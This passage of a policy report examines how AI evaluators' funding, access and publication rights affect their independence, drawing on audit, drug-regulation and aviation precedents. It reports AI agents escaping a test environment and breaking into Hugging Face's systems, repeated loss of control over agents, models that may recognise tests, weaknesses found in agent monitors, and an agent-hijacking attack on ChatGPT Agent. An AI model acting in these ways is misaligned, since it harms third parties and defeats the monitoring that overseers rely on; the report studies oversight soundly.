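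Reputation might also keep a paid examiner honest. Sam Bonsall, an accounting researcher at Penn State, and his colleagues argue that rating agencies paid by issuers act responsibly because they have a reputation to protect. That is more plausible for an established agency than for a new evaluator that may not survive losing a customer. According to Smeal Magazine's *Does Reputation Matter to Rating Agencies?*, Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue at least 95% of corporate bond ratings, so a company that dislikes one agency's opinion has few alternatives. But well-known examiners can still fail. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud.

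### Industry-sponsored medical research

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether sponsors get the results they want. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

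The main measure was the risk ratio, which here is the share of sponsored studies reporting a given result divided by the share of independently funded studies reporting it. For favourable results on whether a treatment worked, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was higher, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). For results on harmful side effects it was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the evidence was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

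Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as well designed as the others on most measures and were more likely to properly prevent patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results (a risk ratio of 0.83). A sponsor can influence a sound study by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, choosing which outcomes to measure or leaving disappointing results unpublished. An AI developer could similarly ask an evaluator to test only the risks on which its model does well.

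The review cannot prove that the money caused the difference. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of treatments that already look promising, so more of their trials would succeed even without bias. But the mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, and readers can catch it if the researchers publish their data.

### Company fees at the US drug regulator

In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required drug companies to pay for reviews of their drugs. Companies had complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too slow, and patients' groups, especially those representing people with AIDS, wanted faster access to new drugs. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human drugs. A company owes its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot take the application to a more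 lenient American regulator.

In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It aimed to review most standard applications within 12 months, later cut to 10, and priority drugs within six. The agency negotiates these goals with the industry before Congress renews the law every five years. The industry as a whole therefore has a say in how the regulator works, although no company can buy approval of a particular drug.

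Reviews did become faster. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (US General Accounting Office, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is mixed. The same report found that companies withdrew about 3.1% of the drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 for safety reasons, and about 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily be due to chance.

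Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. These drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. The original estimate put their odds of withdrawal at about five times those of other drugs, with a very wide margin of error.

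FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs and that they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but stood by the conclusion, and a 2012 follow-up reported the same pattern. Some doubt remains, because difficult applications take longer to review and so may be more likely to finish near a deadline. More broadly, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that faster access to drugs had saved well over 100,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost through drugs that were later withdrawn.

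If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the money, since the fees also paid for more reviewers. A small AI safety body that accepts developers' money should therefore look closely at promises about speed. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, far less time than any FDA review takes, and no law protected its right to ask for more.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

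The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check parts of new aircraft on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' employees also know the aircraft better than most outsiders could. But Boeing paid and managed the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA. Under a system introduced in the 2000s, Boeing also selected them, and they reported to the FAA mostly through a unit inside the company.

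Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing's representatives had not always told the FAA what they knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several representatives learned of this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

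An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported similar signs of pressure in 2019. It also found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and did not properly understand the software, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. Even when the FAA had its own engineers on a question, its managers sometimes overruled them at Boeing's urging, according to the House committee.

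Unlike some other inquiries, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system of letting company employees act for the FAA was sound and should continue, with improvements. Congress kept the system but tightened it later that year. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law restricts interference by their managers. This implies that an engineer on loan from a developer to a small AI safety body should answer to that body during the loan and report problems to it directly. The body also needs someone on its own staff who understands the work well enough to notice what the engineer leaves out.

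### What carries over to AI evaluation

Taking the choice of examiner away from the examined company is the reform that carries over best to frontier AI. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who conducts the tests, who pays and what becomes public. Gujarat's factories had less control under the old system, because the state fixed which pollutants an auditor had to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for favourable auditors, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

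Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they did broadly interchangeable work. AI evaluators specialise, so a lottery might assign a biology question to a group that studies cyberattacks. A fund could instead choose between the two or three organisations competent in a given subject. It could also keep the same evaluator for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where an examiner needs time to learn a client's affairs. An evaluator that has spent months learning a developer's internal systems would be expensive to replace every year.

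A Gujarat auditor that upset one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of possible customers. Developers also have few evaluators to choose from, just as bond issuers have few rating agencies, but this protects an evaluator only if the developer needs an outside opinion. Some laws will create that need. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues, while a California law passed in September 2026 sets up a system for approving evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

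A small body could adopt back-checks more cheaply than any other part of the Gujarat system, by paying a second team to repeat a sample of its tests. But they would work less well than in Gujarat, where auditors and colleges measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, and the law set the limit. AI has no settled equivalent, and two honest evaluators can reach different answers because they prompted a model differently or gave it different tools. The model may also change between tests. A bonus for matching the second team's results could reward evaluators for using the same methods and making the same mistakes. Until standards improve, it makes more sense to use repeat tests to find errors and ask for explanations than to set pay.

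Bond ratings can be checked against defaults, because researchers can see which agency had expected them. An evaluator that calls a model safe may not face such a test for years, and for the most serious risks everyone hopes it never comes. Reputation therefore disciplines AI evaluators less than it does rating agencies. Publishing the test plan beforehand, and as much of the data as security allows, would let outsiders check the work sooner, including whether the conclusions match the results.

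Even an accurate report may change little if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's worst polluters reduced their pollution under a regulator that had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the sampled plants in the year before the trial. Most AI evaluators can only publish their findings or warn, and a developer that has agreed to nothing in advance can release the model anyway.

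## Support without cash: model access, computing credits and embedded evaluators

An evaluator that turns down a developer's money may still depend on its in-kind support, such as computing credits, access to unreleased models, staff time, equipment or a desk in its office. METR, for example, has received model access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. In 2026 developers also began hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

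### Credits, models and inside knowledge

Computing credits let a small body run more tests and longer ones. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in one experiment, and at that limit a hundred runs would cost $1 million. But a developer's credits usually work only on its own models, so they encourage the recipient to use that company's products and cannot cover a comparison with a rival's. If the credits lapse halfway through a study, the evaluator must find cash for the remaining runs or publish results from half a sample. The developer can normally see how the recipient spends its credits, which may give the developer early notice of a finding.

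Developers can give evaluators different levels of access to a model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so an evaluator needs the second version to measure that ability. OpenAI also gave METR answers to a questionnaire and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which it reasons before answering. This text can reveal whether the model is treating the task as a possible test.

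A developer can limit an evaluator's access to a model without refusing it, for instance by withholding the model's reasoning or sharing the model only a few days before launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limits on access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so an evaluator has little to cite when a developer offers less than the evaluator asked for.

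The access to GPT-5.6 Sol also came with conditions, even though no money changed hands. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account, although they cannot know what an earlier draft contained.

Developers can also share internal information. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft review by one of its internal teams, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, which readers had to take on trust.

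Such knowledge can restrict an evaluator long after the project ends. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may hesitate to publish a similar finding it later reaches from public sources, in case the company suspects a leak. Evaluators can partly remedy this by telling readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

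### Why free access is not neutral

A small body can save part of a grant to use if it falls out with the donor, but it cannot save up access to next year's models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in a report carried by The Indian Express that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

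The same report contains better evidence, because it comes from evaluators describing their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said these edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting.

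OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone for there to be pressure to soften the wording. METR and Redwood were also thinking of future investigations, perhaps by other organisations, which makes the pressure harder to resist because softening a sentence can seem responsible. An evaluator with no financial tie to the developer would feel the same pressure.

Withdrawing access also has a downside for the developer, because a company that has publicly promised outside scrutiny would have to explain why it had shut out a well-known evaluator. This protects METR better than it protects a new organisation whose disappearance few people would notice.

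### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

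*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

A similar exercise took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documentation and could speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They too found weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood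 could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

The Hugging Face investigation was a separate project, which OpenAI originally planned to last two days. It grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

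The team was also too small for the volume of material. Its two METR employees and one Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team's findings are therefore more reliable than any conclusion that there was nothing else to find.

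In September the two companies' chief executives promised more lasting arrangements. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. That month evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to their findings when making decisions.

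At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. One of the four safety measures in the one-page accord commits the companies to working with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord does not set out how these reviews should work, so a company could claim to have met this commitment with anything from a consultant's review of documents to a permanent team of outsiders.

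### The October dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

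Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms differ from those of the summer monitoring exercise, which METR and Redwood had not yet published when OpenAI replied.

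The companies' main concern was that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. Such a bar could be a burden for the evaluators, because so few people can do the work. Charnock and colleagues agree that on-site evaluators are likely to see sensitive information, sometimes by accident, and suggest keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and limiting what they can take away. They add that developers may also fear that evaluators will discover improprieties that would cause legal or reputational trouble.

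A company can fairly redact a passage to protect a trade secret but not to avoid embarrassment, though one passage can involve both. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, details of a model's training may be valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model learned to deceive. An evaluator gives readers some protection if it can report that something was redacted and how important it is, even if it cannot reveal the contents.

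### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators, without publishing material that could help attackers or competitors.

The team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries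 that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. In return, the team accepts binding confidentiality terms and works apart from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team's six members with fewer colleagues who can check their reasoning.

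Other evaluators start with less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| One | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Two | More internal information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Three | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier two |

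METR is the only organization in tier three. SecureBio is in tier one and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Once SecureBio finishes, Anthropic will consider giving it wider access and publication rights. Anthropic has reason to start cautiously, since it needs to know that a new partner can keep secrets and has the right skills. But the company that approves a tier-one evaluator's report also decides on its promotion, which puts the evaluator in an awkward position. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing the promotion criteria in advance and excluding the content of reports from them.

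Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of it, but it is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for the first phase of Accenture's work. Anthropic thinks government or a dedicated fund should pay for such evaluations in the long run.

Six people may be too few for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports and test results, and that whatever it missed would go unreviewed. The two METR employees and one Redwood researcher at OpenAI had that problem even though they were examining a single incident. METR's embedded team can at least stay longer, which gives it time to learn where to look.

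### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine different parts of its work. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire, a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying, specialises in interpretability, the study of how models process information internally.

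| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Contact with OpenAI's staff | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear; the first phase covers one run | None mentioned in OpenAI's description | None; METR does not accept any |
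| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Researchers who can provide context | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Unclear |

OpenAI has previously said that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors in money, credits or both. Apollo and Goodfire may therefore be paid, but coverage of the scheme does not make the terms clear.

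Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six embedded at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI will provide code, training data and intermediate versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can refuse a request on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

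Apollo plans to publish two reports. In an explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo says it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as system records. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing gossip, and an attestation puts OpenAI on record. But OpenAI may refuse to attest to something true, and Apollo could then report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

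METR's first assignment at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in one very large run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

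Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will get access to a handful of models, including at least one available only within OpenAI, along with selected tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

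Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so it would see a worrying result about an unreleased model, but the public would not. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce expects a broader assessment to follow in early 2027.

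Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. It will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This work may make models safer, but Goodfire is badly placed to judge a system it was hired to improve.

Narrow assignments have some advantages. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them, and each organisation works on a subject it knows well. But nobody has a general view. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to be able to find problems that no one thought to ask about, which is difficult when the developer has approved the subject, the models and the people to interview.

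### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several researchers concluded that the scheme fell well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). That would discourage an employee who wanted to raise a concern privately.

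thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate and gave each of them different terms.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

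The critics are right about access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so the lack of standards does not fully explain the limits. Charnock and colleagues offer a workable definition of such access: access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to this, though it excludes model architecture.

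OpenAI offers better publication terms than Anthropic. Apollo and Transluce can publish their conclusions about OpenAI's models subject to redactions, whereas SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A small body choosing between the two companies' offers should therefore compare the terms given to organisations in its position, rather than rely on METR's terms at Anthropic, which are a poor guide to what a newcomer would get.

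### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had also cast doubt on its promise by dismissing three employees who worked on safety. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety.

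The three describe OpenAI as backing away from its promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

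The two accounts are compatible, since the employees may have broken the company's rules while OpenAI was also narrowing its promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious with the four assessors. An engineer who is unsure what he may share has a strong reason to say little, because he could lose his job, whereas an assessor risks at most a project. Anthropic's staff have more protection because they were told to treat METR's team as colleagues, although the value of that instruction depends on what happens the first time someone shares too much.

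### Resident inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is legal, but Krell thinks the comparison works against the company because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

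Charnock and colleagues cite American laws on the inspection of banks and nuclear power plants. The banking statute lets federal examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The nuclear rules require a plant's operator to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to the usual identity, security and safety checks. The operator must also provide free office space if the regulator asks for it.

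A nuclear inspector and a METR evaluator may both work at a desk provided by the company they examine. The nuclear operator must provide the desk whatever the inspector finds, so the free space does no harm. The inspector also doesn't need the operator's goodwill to get into the next plant, and so has one less reason for the caution that METR and Redwood described. Anthropic, by contrast, has offered the desk voluntarily, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement.

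Inspectors can also rely on their agencies' powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator or suspend its licence, and banking regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An embedded AI evaluator can publish, complain about redactions or take a concern to the developer's board. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually refer serious problems to a government body when a company's own procedures have failed, though a referral would help only if that body could act on it.

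Resident inspection is also continuous. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because models and internal practices change quickly. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are long compared with earlier AI evaluations, but OpenAI could change its monitoring the week after either team leaves. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to resident inspection.

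The annual audits that Illinois will require only partly close the gap, because developers will have to use an auditor but will still hire their own, as the factories in Gujarat did.

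## Partnerships with government institutes and regulators

Some government bodies that deal with frontier developers, such as UK AISI and CAISI, test models. Others, such as state attorneys general, enforce the law. A developer and a testing institute can work together for years because both want to find a model's faults before attackers do. An enforcement body, however, has to expect companies to stop helping once they face a penalty.

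The European AI Office can both test general-purpose models and enforce the rules on their providers, whom the European Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An office with both powers should treat developers' help as cautiously as a prosecutor would, because it cannot know in advance which of them it will have to fine.

### California's suit against OpenAI

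On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about their safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

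In 2025, before he sued OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was among the officials who cleared the company's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement with it that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO article. After the hack, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta then opened an investigation and served a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

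By the time of the suit, Bonta's office was complaining that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so nobody outside the company knew the full extent of the problem. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. It had given the office at least some information, because the complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

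If Bonta's office had been using OpenAI's computing credits and engineers, it could have lost both when it sued. The engineers would still have worked for the defendant, and the state might have needed them as witnesses. If a rival such as Anthropic had supplied the experts instead, OpenAI's complaint about being singled out would have sounded more convincing. An enforcement body can accept information that a company volunteers, but it needs its own staff to judge whether it is complete.

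### What developers give the US and UK institutes

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and kept its main tasks, including the voluntary agreements, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

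*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified settings. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never seen. Specialists from other government agencies can also take part. In August the White House finalised a further voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

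OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects in more detail. In July 2025, CAISI's staff looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

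UK AISI's project lasted longer, from May to August 2025. Its testers tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the software that monitors users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that they could keep testing. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to more than a dozen detailed reports.

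In these accounts the developer provides access and staff time, the institute provides expert testing, and neither NIST nor OpenAI mentions any payment. The arrangement suits a testing institute because the company gets something it would otherwise have to buy, which gives the institute some bargaining power. However, according to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded by the end that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and in doing so it was partly judging its own work. It was probably right, but another team would be better placed to certify the result.

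UK AISI has since announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed an agreement like the American one with UK AISI.

CAISI's recent history shows that an institute can lack independence even if it takes no money from developers. In 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the administration could tone down findings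 to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Meanwhile, regardless of the agreements' terms, the public learns less from the developers' cooperation than it did before.

Keeping testing separate from other government business has a practical benefit. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the dispute led to two lawsuits. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI that spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That would have been harder if one agency had been responsible for both the testing and the dispute.

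### Agreements in smaller countries

Institutes in smaller countries can usually offer a developer less technical capacity but more knowledge of languages and local conditions. In late 2024 Singapore's digital regulator ran an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested models supplied by Anthropic, Cohere and Meta for cultural bias in several languages. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 to work together on evaluation methods. In 2026 it made an agreement with Australia to share findings about its models' abilities and risks with the Australian institute and take part in joint evaluations.

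Anthropic's 2026 memorandum with Rwanda covers health, education and public services, and Anthropic supplies its models, training and credits. The agreement may be valuable to Rwanda, but it makes the government a user of the company's products and gives it no role in examining them. A ministry that comes to rely on one developer's models could also find it awkward to regulate that developer later.

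### The Alignment Project

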